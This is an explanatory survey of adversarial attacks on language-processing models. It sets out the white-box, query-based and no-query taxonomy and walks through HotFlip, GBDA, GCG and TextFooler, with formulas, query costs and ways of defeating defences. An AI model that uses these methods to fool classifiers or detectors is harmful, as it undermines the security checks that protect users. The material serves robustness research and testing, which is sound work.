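# Model-aware, half-model-agnostic and pure-model-agnostic attacks on language-processing models

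## The three kinds of attack and what each attacker may see

An adversarial attack on a language-processing model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. These models classify text, answer questions about a passage, translate, or hold a conversation. Researchers attack them to find security holes and gaps in what the models have learned. Attackers differ in their access to the model. Some have a full copy of it, some can only send it text and read its output, and some must finish preparing the attack before they see any output. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, named these situations model-aware, half-model-agnostic and pure-model-agnostic.

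### One film review, three attackers

Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, reproduce an example from Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, who attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The classifier labelled one short review negative with 78.0% confidence. The review contained the sentence "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." Alzantot and colleagues changed each "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and, elsewhere in the review, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The edited review still reads as negative, but the classifier labelled it positive with 59.8% confidence. It is an adversarial example, an altered input that the model gets wrong although a human reader would still get it right. The model under attack is called the target model or, in many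 papers, the "victim".

A model-aware attacker has the target's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can therefore repeat the target's whole calculation. The calculation starts by splitting the review into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and ends with a probability for each possible label. The loss is a single number that measures how bad those probabilities are, given the right answer. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. That probability was 0.78 for the original review, which makes the loss about 0.25. After the edit, the probability was 0.402 and the loss about 0.91. With only two labels, the answer flips once the loss passes 0.69, so the attacker tries to raise the loss above that value.

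The gradient gives, for each number in the target's representation of the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) explains that one forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate how every possible single replacement in the text would change the loss. The attacker can therefore rank "horrific" against all the alternatives without trying any of them. The ranking is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a word is a larger change.

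A half-model-agnostic attacker sees none of the model's internals. This attacker sends in the review, reads "negative, 78.0%", replaces one "terrible", sends it in again and checks whether the 78.0% has fallen. Each trial is a query, and the number allowed per example is the query budget. Alzantot and colleagues worked this way. Their search depended on score access, meaning that the target returned its probabilities. Under label-only access, the attacker would have read "negative" after every trial until one worked, with no sign of whether the changes were helping. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that most real services don't return confidence scores.

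A pure-model-agnostic attacker has the review and some general ideas about what trips up text models: misspellings, say, or unusual synonyms. This attacker might well write "horrific" too, but would never learn of the 78.0%, and would find out whether the change had worked only after committing to it. (Researchers who study such attacks do read the target's outputs in the end, to count the errors. What matters is whether any output influenced the choice of edit.)

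### Too sensitive and too stable

The classifier changed its answer when the meaning had not changed, a fault called over-sensitivity. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew attention to the opposite fault, over-stability, in which a model keeps its answer, or accepts a look-alike, although the meaning is different. In their example, a question asks where Nikola Tesla moved in 1880, and an over-stable model treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as an answer because so many of the words match. Jia and Liang observed that adversarial examples for images exploit over-sensitivity, since faint noise does not change what a picture shows. By contrast, changing one word of a text can change its meaning.

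Niu and Bansal studied both faults in dialogue models. If a user's "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", the model's reply should stay the same. If "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", the reply should change, so the attack succeeds when it doesn't, as when the model still offers to bring coffee.

An attacker can look for either fault with gradients, with queries, or with only a knowledge of grammar.

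### The definitions and the claim that came with them

The three names come from the related-work section of Niu and Bansal's 2018 paper. They wrote that earlier work had separated model-aware strategies, which use the target model's parameters, from model-agnostic ones, which do not. They split the model-agnostic group in two. A half-model-agnostic adversary has no access to the parameters but is "allowed to probe the target model and observe its output" to craft inputs. A pure-model-agnostic adversary has no access even to the outputs while creating the inputs, "and is thus more generalizable across models/tasks".

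The "thus" in that last clause marks an inference from the definition. Niu and Bansal tried their own strategies, all of them pure-model-agnostic, on three dialogue models and two tasks, but ran no model-aware or half-model-agnostic attack for comparison. The claim that the pure kind generalises better therefore has to be treated as a hypothesis.

The term "generalizable" has some merit, because an attack developed without any contact with the target cannot have been fitted to that target's peculiarities. But the term can mean either that an attacker can run the attack on any model or that the attack will fool any model it is run on. The definition guarantees only the first, at least for models that accept the same sort of input. An attack could therefore be easy to run on any model but weak against all of them.

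An attack fitted to one model can also fool others, which is called transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made adversarial images by optimising against one network. A relatively large fraction of the images also fooled networks with different settings, or networks trained on entirely separate data. If models widely share blind spots, an attack fitted precisely to one may work on many others.

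### The same kinds under current names

Few papers now use Niu and Bansal's labels. The usual equivalents are these.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker has while making the input | Names in current use |
|---|---|---|
| Model-aware | The target's parameters, and so its gradients | White-box |
| Half-model-agnostic | The target's outputs on trial inputs, as probabilities or as bare answers | Query-based black-box; "soft-label" or "score-based" with probabilities, "hard-label" or "decision-based" without |
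| Pure-model-agnostic | Neither parameters nor outputs of the target | No-query black-box; also transfer-based, if the target's outputs played no part |

The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, AI 100-2, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. Its current edition (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training). NIST extends the term to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around the particular model and defence under test. Black-box attackers have minimal knowledge, sometimes none, and "might have query access". Gray-box attackers have a level of knowledge between the two.

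This does not fully match the older scheme. Someone who downloads a model's weights but cannot get its training data is a gray-box attacker by that definition, and NIST gives almost exactly this case as an example. But when NIST discusses evasion attacks, which target a finished model in use, it describes the white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters, so the downloader qualifies. This narrower sense matches "model-aware", since an attacker needs only the parameters to compute a gradient.

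The term "black-box" causes more trouble. NIST's general definition covers both attackers who can query the target and attackers who cannot, the two groups that Niu and Bansal wanted to distinguish. Individual papers vary even more. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query the model but cannot access its parameters, yet the black-box adversary in its experiments picks character edits at random, without using queries to choose them. In *HotFlip*, by the same lead author, the black-box adversary also tries random character changes, but it queries the classifier with them. Huq and Pervin classify as "black-box" both the typing errors that Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk fed to translation systems, which required no queries, and attacks that score each word by its effect on the target's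 output.

Some black-box attacks query the model many times. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) describes one that draws 20 candidate texts in each of 50 rounds, for up to 1,000 queries per text. One of Jia and Liang's attacks can use thousands. A claim that a model withstood "black-box attacks" might therefore mean that it was tested against a few random typos, or against an attacker who queried it a thousand times about a single review. The label tells readers very little unless it comes with the number of queries and the form of the outputs the attacker saw.

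The term "transfer-based" has a milder version of the same fault. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker works on a stand-in model, which papers call a surrogate or substitute, and then sends the result to the target. The attacker has the stand-in's parameters and usually computes its gradients, but the attack is not model-aware with respect to the target. Its kind depends on how the attacker got the stand-in. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train stand-ins for image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and fooled the classifiers at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. That attack is half-model-agnostic because the stand-ins were trained on the targets' outputs. NIST notes that other researchers train several stand-ins without explicitly querying the target. Those attacks are pure-model-agnostic, even if they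 compute gradients on the stand-ins.

Recent work on large language models mixes the two. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a stand-in model on the labels that the target gives to 50 texts, then attack the stand-in. They report a best attack success rate, the share of inputs the target first got right that the attack turns into errors, of 50.81% with one query per text. That is very few queries, but the attack falls on the half-model-agnostic side because it uses the target's outputs.

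### Works on the wrong list

Niu and Bansal's definitions are clear enough, but several of the works they cite as examples do not fit them. They list Szegedy and colleagues as half-model-agnostic, and also Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Both papers compute gradients of the network under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues change an image *x* by adding

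η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, y the correct label, ε a small step size, and θ the model's parameters. An attacker without θ cannot evaluate the formula. Szegedy and colleagues search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, using an optimiser that runs on the network's own loss, and NIST says outright that their technique requires white-box access.

Both papers report that their examples fool other networks, and Niu and Bansal may have had this transfer in mind. An example transferred to a second network by an attacker who hasn't seen that network's outputs is pure-model-agnostic with respect to that network, so transfer would not justify the classification.

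The work of Papernot and colleagues fits the same list, but two other papers on it fit less well. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that plants crafted examples in the training data, before the model is in use. It also follows a gradient, derived from the trained classifier's optimal solution. *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models* (Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues, 2017) impairs one component of a system that converses about images and measures how performance changes, which is closer to a diagnostic test than to a search for inputs that fail.

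The pure-model-agnostic list includes Jia and Liang, but only one of their four attacks, AddOneSent, makes no use of the target model. Their main attack, AddSent, prepares up to five distracting sentences without using the model, then runs the model on each and keeps the one that does the most damage. These few queries make it half-model-agnostic. This misclassification matters for the claim about generality because the paper's headline result, a drop in average score from 75% to 36% across sixteen question-answering models, comes from AddSent. Readers who trust the list will credit that drop to a pure-model-agnostic attack.

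### Choices that have nothing to do with access

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides an attack into a goal, a set of permitted transformations, a search method and a set of constraints. The attacker's access to the model mainly affects the search method. The other three can vary independently of access, and comparisons between kinds of attacker are misleading when they do.

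An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The two goals are the same when a model chooses between only two labels, but in translation a targeted attack is much harder. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou garbled the German word "Psychotherapeut" so that the English translation called a man a psychopath. They also tried to remove a chosen word from a translation while leaving the rest intact, which they call a controlled attack.

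Attacks also differ in the unit of text they edit. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" A character-level attack changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic". A word-level attack changes "movie" to "film", and a phrase-level attack replaces the same word with "cinematic experience". An attacker can also leave the original text alone and insert a new sentence, as Jia and Liang do.

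Limits on the edit are easy to overlook and can matter more than anything else. An attacker may cap the number of changed characters, require that a replacement be the same part of speech, or require that the result stay close in meaning according to some automatic measure. In *HotFlip*, an attack allowed to alter up to 10% of the characters in a news item fooled a topic classifier on more than 90% of items, even when the wrong label had to come with 90% confidence. The paper also adapts the method to swap whole words in film reviews, with at most two swaps and strict rules about similarity and grammar. This version succeeded on 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. The attacker had full gradient access both times, but the classifiers and datasets differed, so the gap is not purely an effect of the rules.

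Looser limits make any attack look stronger, so Roth and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across attacks with different constraints. The warning applies equally to comparisons between kinds of access. If a model-aware attack may rewrite a fifth of the characters and a pure-model-agnostic one may drop only a single word, the difference in damage reflects how much each attack may change the text at least as much as what each attacker knows about the model.

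## Model-aware attacks that use the target's gradients

A model-aware attacker uses the target's weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces the model reads) and a computer that can run the model both forwards and backwards. The backward run starts from the loss and works back through every layer to compute the gradient. Standard software packages already do this calculation because training a model requires it. Using the gradient to attack the model is harder, because the methods that work on images do not work on text without modification.

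### Why the image method does not carry over

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked image models by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The result is still a valid image. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no word is a hundredth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". A model does turn each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly. But the new list will almost never match a real token, so the attacker can't type it. Rounding to the nearest real token rarely helps, since after a small change the nearest token is usually the original one.

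An image attacker can also keep the result unnoticeable by capping the change to each pixel. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that text has no equally simple cap, since a one-word edit can reverse the meaning. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) add in *TEXTGRAD* that the choice of which word to change and the choice of replacement depend on each other, so an attacker has to make both choices together. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work showing that the general search problem is NP-hard even for some mathematically simple classifiers. This means nobody knows an efficient method guaranteed to find the most damaging set of edits.

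### HotFlip: ranking every edit at once

Text can't be changed in small steps, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient only to rank edits. Their method, HotFlip, represents the input in "one-hot" form. With an alphabet of three letters, *a* is (1, 0, 0), *b* is (0, 1, 0) and *c* is (0, 0, 1), and a text is a row of such triples. Changing an *a* to a *b* means subtracting 1 from the first slot of its triple and adding 1 to the second, so the edit is a vector *v* with −1 in one place, +1 in another and zeros everywhere else.

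If *x* is the input and J the loss, the usual linear approximation gives

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v.

Because *v* has only two non-zero entries, the last term shrinks to a difference between two partial derivatives. For a flip from *a* to *b* at the *j*-th character of the *i*-th word,

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾.

HotFlip needs only one backward pass to rank every flip because the pass produces a derivative for every slot, including those that currently hold a zero. To score a flip, the attacker only has to subtract the current symbol's derivative from the replacement's.

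Suppose the text is "bac" and the backward pass returns the derivatives below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Position | Current letter | Derivative for *a* | Derivative for *b* | Derivative for *c* | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | to *a*: −0.2; to *c*: +0.5 |
| 2 | a | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | to *b*: −0.4; to *c*: +0.6 |
| 3 | c | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | to *a*: −0.1; to *b*: −0.3 |

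The best flip changes the second letter to *c*, which gives "bcc" and an estimated rise of 0.6. The largest derivative in the table is 0.9, for *c* at position 1, but that flip also removes a *b* whose derivative is 0.4, so its estimated rise is only 0.5.

A 200-character news item with a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 single-character flips, and testing each would take a separate forward pass. The method uses the target's gradients to avoid testing every flip this way.

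Insertions and deletions fit the same scheme. Inserting a letter moves every later letter in the word one place along, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat the insertion as a series of flips and add up the estimates for each flip. They then divide the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because otherwise an edit would score higher just for moving more letters.

In one example, a news item about the South African township of Soweto describes "a mood of optimism". Replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%).

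### Making several edits

When one flip is not enough, the simplest approach is a greedy search. The attacker makes the best flip, runs a forward and backward pass on the altered text, and uses the new gradients to pick the next flip. The attacker recomputes the gradients because each flip changes the effect of the next one.

Greedy search can choose the wrong first flip. In the invented example, it moves to "bcc" for a gain of 0.6. Suppose the best flip from there adds only 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The runner-up, "cac", started at 0.5, but its best next flip might add 0.8, for a total of 1.3. A beam search with a width of two would keep both texts and find the better pair of flips. Making *r* edits with a beam of width *b* takes on the order of *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every flip directly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the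 text and the size of the alphabet.

With a beam size of ten, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of a news item's characters to get a wrong label at 50% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether people could still classify the altered items. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones, so most of the altered items count as adversarial examples.

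HotFlip's beam search ranks a sequence of edits by adding up the estimated changes in loss, so errors in the estimates accumulate. In their later work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the measured loss for the edits already made and an estimate only for the next one, which worked better. They also described a faster "one-shot" version that picks the best edit for each word from a single backward pass and makes all the edits together. It ignores how the edits affect one another, but it is fast enough to produce adversarial examples during training.

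### How far the estimate can be trusted

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the estimate's accuracy in the translation paper. They flipped one character in every word of each sentence in a German test set, choosing the flip with the best estimate each time, and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. The estimates also varied less than the true values, an error that Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the linear approximation.

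They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because the correlation compares whole sentences, each with many flips made together, whereas an attacker needs to rank the possible flips within one sentence. Sentence length may also have raised the correlation, since both the estimated and the actual loss add up over more words in longer sentences.

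*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a HotFlip-style attack to GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token of a text. The attack randomly selects up to 30% of the token positions. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on every candidate, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The average loss reached 8.91 with a shortlist of one, where the gradient alone determines the replacement, and 11.65 with a shortlist of 100.

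Clean text had a loss of 3.92, and random replacement of 30% of the tokens gave about 8.5. The token ranked first by the gradient was therefore barely better than a random one, although the comparison is loose because the attack discarded replacements that failed to raise the loss and the random edits were unfiltered. Most of the improvement from a longer shortlist came early, with each extra candidate adding 0.22 to the loss up to a shortlist of five, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100. This suggests that the gradient is much more useful for narrowing a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to a few dozen than for identifying the best one.

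### Attacking a table of probabilities

Guo and colleagues introduced the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) in 2021. It makes the text continuous during the search, so that ordinary gradient descent applies. HotFlip instead moves from one real text to another and uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each change.

The attacker sets up a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. At the position of "terrible", the row might assign 0.7 to "terrible", 0.2 to "horrific" and 0.1 to "awful" (again, invented numbers). The model can process this mixture if it receives a blend of the three tokens' embeddings in the same proportions. The attacker can change the blend in small steps, and the gradient gives the best direction for each step.

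But the attacker eventually needs real words, and a blend that fools the model may fall apart when the attacker picks one token per position. GBDA therefore trains on blends that resemble random draws from the table. The tool for this is the Gumbel-softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

Here π̃ᵢⱼ is the weight of token *j* at position *i*, each *g* is a fresh random number from a Gumbel distribution, and T is the temperature. The random numbers vary which token gets the most weight, as a real draw would. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the blend is almost a real word. The formula is smooth for any T above zero, so the gradient can pass through it to Θ.

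The attacker then minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over such draws:

ℒ(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · ρ(x, π̃).

The term ℓ is the right label's score minus the best wrong label's score, plus a safety allowance, and it drops to zero once a wrong label leads by that allowance. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a separate language model, which is high for clumsy or broken text. The term ρ measures how far the meaning has drifted from the original *x*, using BERTScore, a similarity score that compares tokens in context. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and meaning count relative to fooling the model. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker draws up to 100 actual texts from the finished table and stops at the first one the model gets wrong.

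Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, though the models they tested are now several generations old. On AG News, a set of news items in four categories, GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, while the strongest earlier attack in their comparison reduced it to 10.6%. On IMDB film reviews, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 7.6% and XLM's from 87.6% to 0.1%.

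Not all of the altered texts are clearly adversarial examples. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model must decide whether one statement contradicts another. The attack changes "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" to "There is varying assigned value", and this counts as a success because the model stops answering "contradiction". But a varying value is different from no value, so a careful reader might change the answer too. The similarity term discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out.

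GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. Each example took about 20 seconds to make and required forward and backward passes through the target, the language model and the similarity model. GBDA outputs a list of tokens, and once the attacker writes them out as text, the target's tokenizer may split that text differently. For instance, it may split a "juicy" made from "jui" and "cy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They also ran a transfer experiment, in which they sent texts drawn from one model's table to other models.

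Hou and colleagues' attack, TextGrad, reduces computation by using a language model to shortlist plausible replacements at each position instead of searching the full vocabulary. It jointly optimises continuous variables for where to edit and which replacement to use, then converts them into discrete choices by random sampling. Against a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of inputs at 3.65 seconds each, compared with 85.7% at 11.44 seconds for GBDA.

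### Gradient attacks on current transformers

Several recent attacks have gone back to HotFlip's formula, with one change. The character version fits only models that read text letter by letter, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note. Current models read tokens, and altering one letter can change how the tokenizer divides the whole word. The attacker therefore swaps whole tokens. If *e(t)* is the embedding of the present token, *e(w)* that of a candidate, and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then

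estimated change in loss = (e(w) − e(t)) · g.

This is the same difference of derivatives as before, carried one layer further into the model.

The formula has spread beyond text classification. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses it to choose tokens for planted documents that mislead systems which look up documents before answering. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) uses it to rename variables and functions in computer code, with gradients from a stand-in model. Because a name has to change everywhere it appears, the attack adds up the gradient over every occurrence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula defensively, to find token swaps that would make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

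Chan and colleagues ran their attack on four sizes of GPT-2 and on two Qwen2.5 models. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions the attack had changed. The gradient-guided tokens did more damage on all six models. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, with up to 5% of tokens replaced, the loss was 4.48 under attack and 3.92 under random replacement, and the model's continuation of the text changed by 24% and 18% respectively, measured by edit distance. At 30%, the changes to the continuation were proportionally closer, at 62% and 57%, presumably because so much random replacement already wrecks the text. The attack did not have to preserve the text's meaning, so the experiment measures how well gradients choose disruptive tokens and does not yield an attack success rate.

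The broadest recent evidence on classification comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They built classifiers from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of the text without changing the original. In each round, it uses the gradient to find promising single-token changes, tests them, and keeps the best.

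Larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. By contrast, attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation. Howe and colleagues also trained models on adversarial examples. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size they studied, although its advantage was smaller with larger models.

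An attack's success against a classifier can overstate the practical threat, because a malicious input that evades detection is useless to the attacker if the changes break it. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests with an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to alter, and found that the detector had limited resistance. But its text-similarity measures do not establish that the altered requests were still valid or still harmful.

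### Who has the weights

All these attacks require the exact model. An attacker can realistically get it when a product runs an unmodified open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Chan and colleagues downloaded their six models from the public repository Hugging Face, and an attacker could do the same with the model behind such a product.

Many products use a modified version of a published model. Howe and colleagues, for example, made their classifiers by replacing the last layer of a published model and training the result on 20,000 examples. Someone who downloaded the published model could compute gradients only for that model, and so would be attacking a similar model instead of the classifier itself. Hidden instructions that a product places around the user's text cause the same problem to a lesser degree, because they also affect the gradients. When a company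 offers a model only through an online service, the attacker has no gradients unless the weights leak.

Developers always have their own model's weights, so many model-aware attacks are most useful as tests that developers run before release and as a source of training examples. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' news experiments, training on HotFlip examples cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

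### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers often describe white-box attacks as worst-case tests. This is accurate about what the attacker knows, but the attack may not find the model's worst failure. A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a different search might have succeeded.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) measured how often HotFlip misses a damaging edit by comparing it with an exhaustive check of every permitted substitution. A character-level classifier of film-review sentences, trained on adversarial examples, kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. HotFlip therefore missed a damaging edit for about half of all the test sentences. The gap was far smaller for a word-level classifier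 (76.8% under HotFlip, 74.6% under the exhaustive check) and for a character-level news classifier (85.5% and 81.6%). Exhaustive checks are rarely practical, since even short edits to a news item could require up to 260,282 forward passes.

An attack's success rate can also depend on its settings. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues reran GBDA against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 42.09% of inputs. In the original experiment, it cut accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. Both teams used a BERT classifier from the same public collection. The altered texts stayed closer to the source texts in the rerun, with an average similarity of 0.93 compared with 0.82, which suggests that the two runs made different trade-offs between attack success and preserving meaning. Neither success rate alone is a good measure of how fragile the classifier is.

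Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, succeeded on 98.51% of the same inputs without gradients. It uses the model's scores and changes single characters, 3.68 per text on average. TextGrad, with full access to the gradients, reached 85.85%. The comparison shows that a model-aware attacker who searches among the wrong kind of edits can miss errors that a less informed attacker finds. It does not show that gradients are useless, because Charmer may insert and delete characters, whereas the two gradient attacks may only swap tokens.

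A defence can also make the gradient uninformative without fixing the model. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately did this by dividing a classifier's raw scores by a small number before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have scores of 3 and 0, the classifier is 95.3% confident. Dividing by 0.1 makes the scores 30 and 0, and the probability of the second label drops to about one in ten trillion. The predicted label stays the same, but small edits hardly change the confidence or the loss, so the gradient is close to zero and rounding errors can obscure what remains.

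On film-review sentences, this trick raised a classifier's accuracy under an attack called TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%. Raina and colleagues then had the attacker rescale the scores to sensible confidence levels, search for adversarial examples on the rescaled model, and use them against the original. Accuracy fell back to 17.82%. TextFooler uses the model's probabilities rather than its gradients, but both kinds of search need small edits to change the loss detectably. Rescaling is an easy adaptive attack for anyone who has the weights.

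The same effect can arise by accident. One published training method, meant to make models more robust, left a classifier almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%, about three times that of an ordinary classifier. After rescaling, its accuracy was 18.36%, which is within the margin of error of an undefended classifier's. Raina and colleagues recommend including this rescaling in every robustness test.

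## Half-model-agnostic attacks that probe the target and read its outputs

TextFooler, the attack that Raina and colleagues made less effective by rescaling a classifier's confidence, needs access to the target's output scores. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a simple baseline, and researchers still compare new attacks with it.

### How TextFooler works

One film-review sentence that Jin and colleagues attacked reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target labelled it negative, which is right. Suppose it gave that label a probability of 0.90. (The probabilities here are invented.)

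The attacker first deletes each word in turn and sends in what remains. Without "contrived" the probability might fall to 0.60, without "totally" to 0.80, and without "characters" to 0.89. The importance of a word *w* in a text *X* with correct label *Y* is the size of the fall:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the probability the target gives to *Y*. So "contrived" scores 0.30, "totally" 0.10 and "characters" 0.01. If a deletion flips the label by itself, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability, which pushes that word up the ranking. It then drops words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

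Next the attacker takes the top word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. The attacker keeps only candidates that are close enough to the original word (a cosine similarity above 0.7), are the same part of speech, and keep the sentence close to its original meaning according to an automatic similarity score. These filters run on the attacker's own computer and require no queries to the target.

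The attacker sends the sentence once for each surviving candidate. If any candidates flip the label, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. If none do, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In the real attack, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", and the target classified the sentence as positive.

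On film-review sentences like this one, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. Jin and colleagues also mixed 100 altered sentences, made to fool an older kind of network, with the originals and asked people to label them all. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time.

### Counting the queries

Attacking a 20-word review takes one query for the original text, 20 for the deletions, and up to 50 for each word the attacker tries to replace. If the attacker tries to replace four words, the total is at most 1 + 20 + 200 = 221 queries. Trying every combination of replacements would take 51²⁰ − 1 queries, a 35-digit number.

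Long texts require many queries to rank the words before the main attack begins. A 230-word review takes 231 queries, one for the original and one for each single-word deletion, so an attacker limited to 200 would run out before finishing the ranking.

Jin and colleagues reported these averages:

| Texts | Average length in words | Queries against a convolutional network | Queries against BERT | Words changed, BERT |
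|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 123 | 166 | 16.7% |
| News items | 43 | 228 | 357 | 22.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 487 | 827 | 13.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 524 | 1,134 | 6.1% |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 3,367 | 4,403 | 11.7% |

The first row fits the arithmetic, since the filters usually leave fewer than 50 candidates. The IMDB row doesn't quite fit. Changing 6.1% of 215 words means about 13 replacements, which should take at most 866 queries, but the average against BERT was 1,134. The extra queries probably come from words the attacker tries to replace but leaves unchanged, and from reviews on which the attack fails.

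*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while keeping the permitted replacements fixed. A plain greedy search tests every replacement for every word before each edit, so its query count grows with the square of the text's length. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with one source of synonyms, it succeeded 93.2% of the time and used 3,668 queries on average. Ranking the words by deletion first cut the average to 364 queries, and the attack still succeeded 91.9% of the time. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 altered texts at once and recombines them, succeeded 96.6% of the time but used 62,346 queries.

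With a different source of synonyms, replacing words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of Yelp reviews with 118 queries, and deletion ranking succeeded on 54.3% with 238. Ranking therefore doubled the number of queries and barely raised the success rate. It helped more with the first source, where random order succeeded on only 72.3%. Jin and colleagues had found a much larger benefit. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on film-review sentences when they picked words at random, compared with 11.5% when they ranked them. But they held the share of changed words at TextFooler's level, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search work through every word if necessary. Ranking seems to matter most when the attacker can change only a few words.

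Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the target's gradient, which a model-aware attacker can compute without deleting words. On the Yelp test used for the random-order comparison, this ranking used fewer queries (94) but did not cause more errors (the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time).

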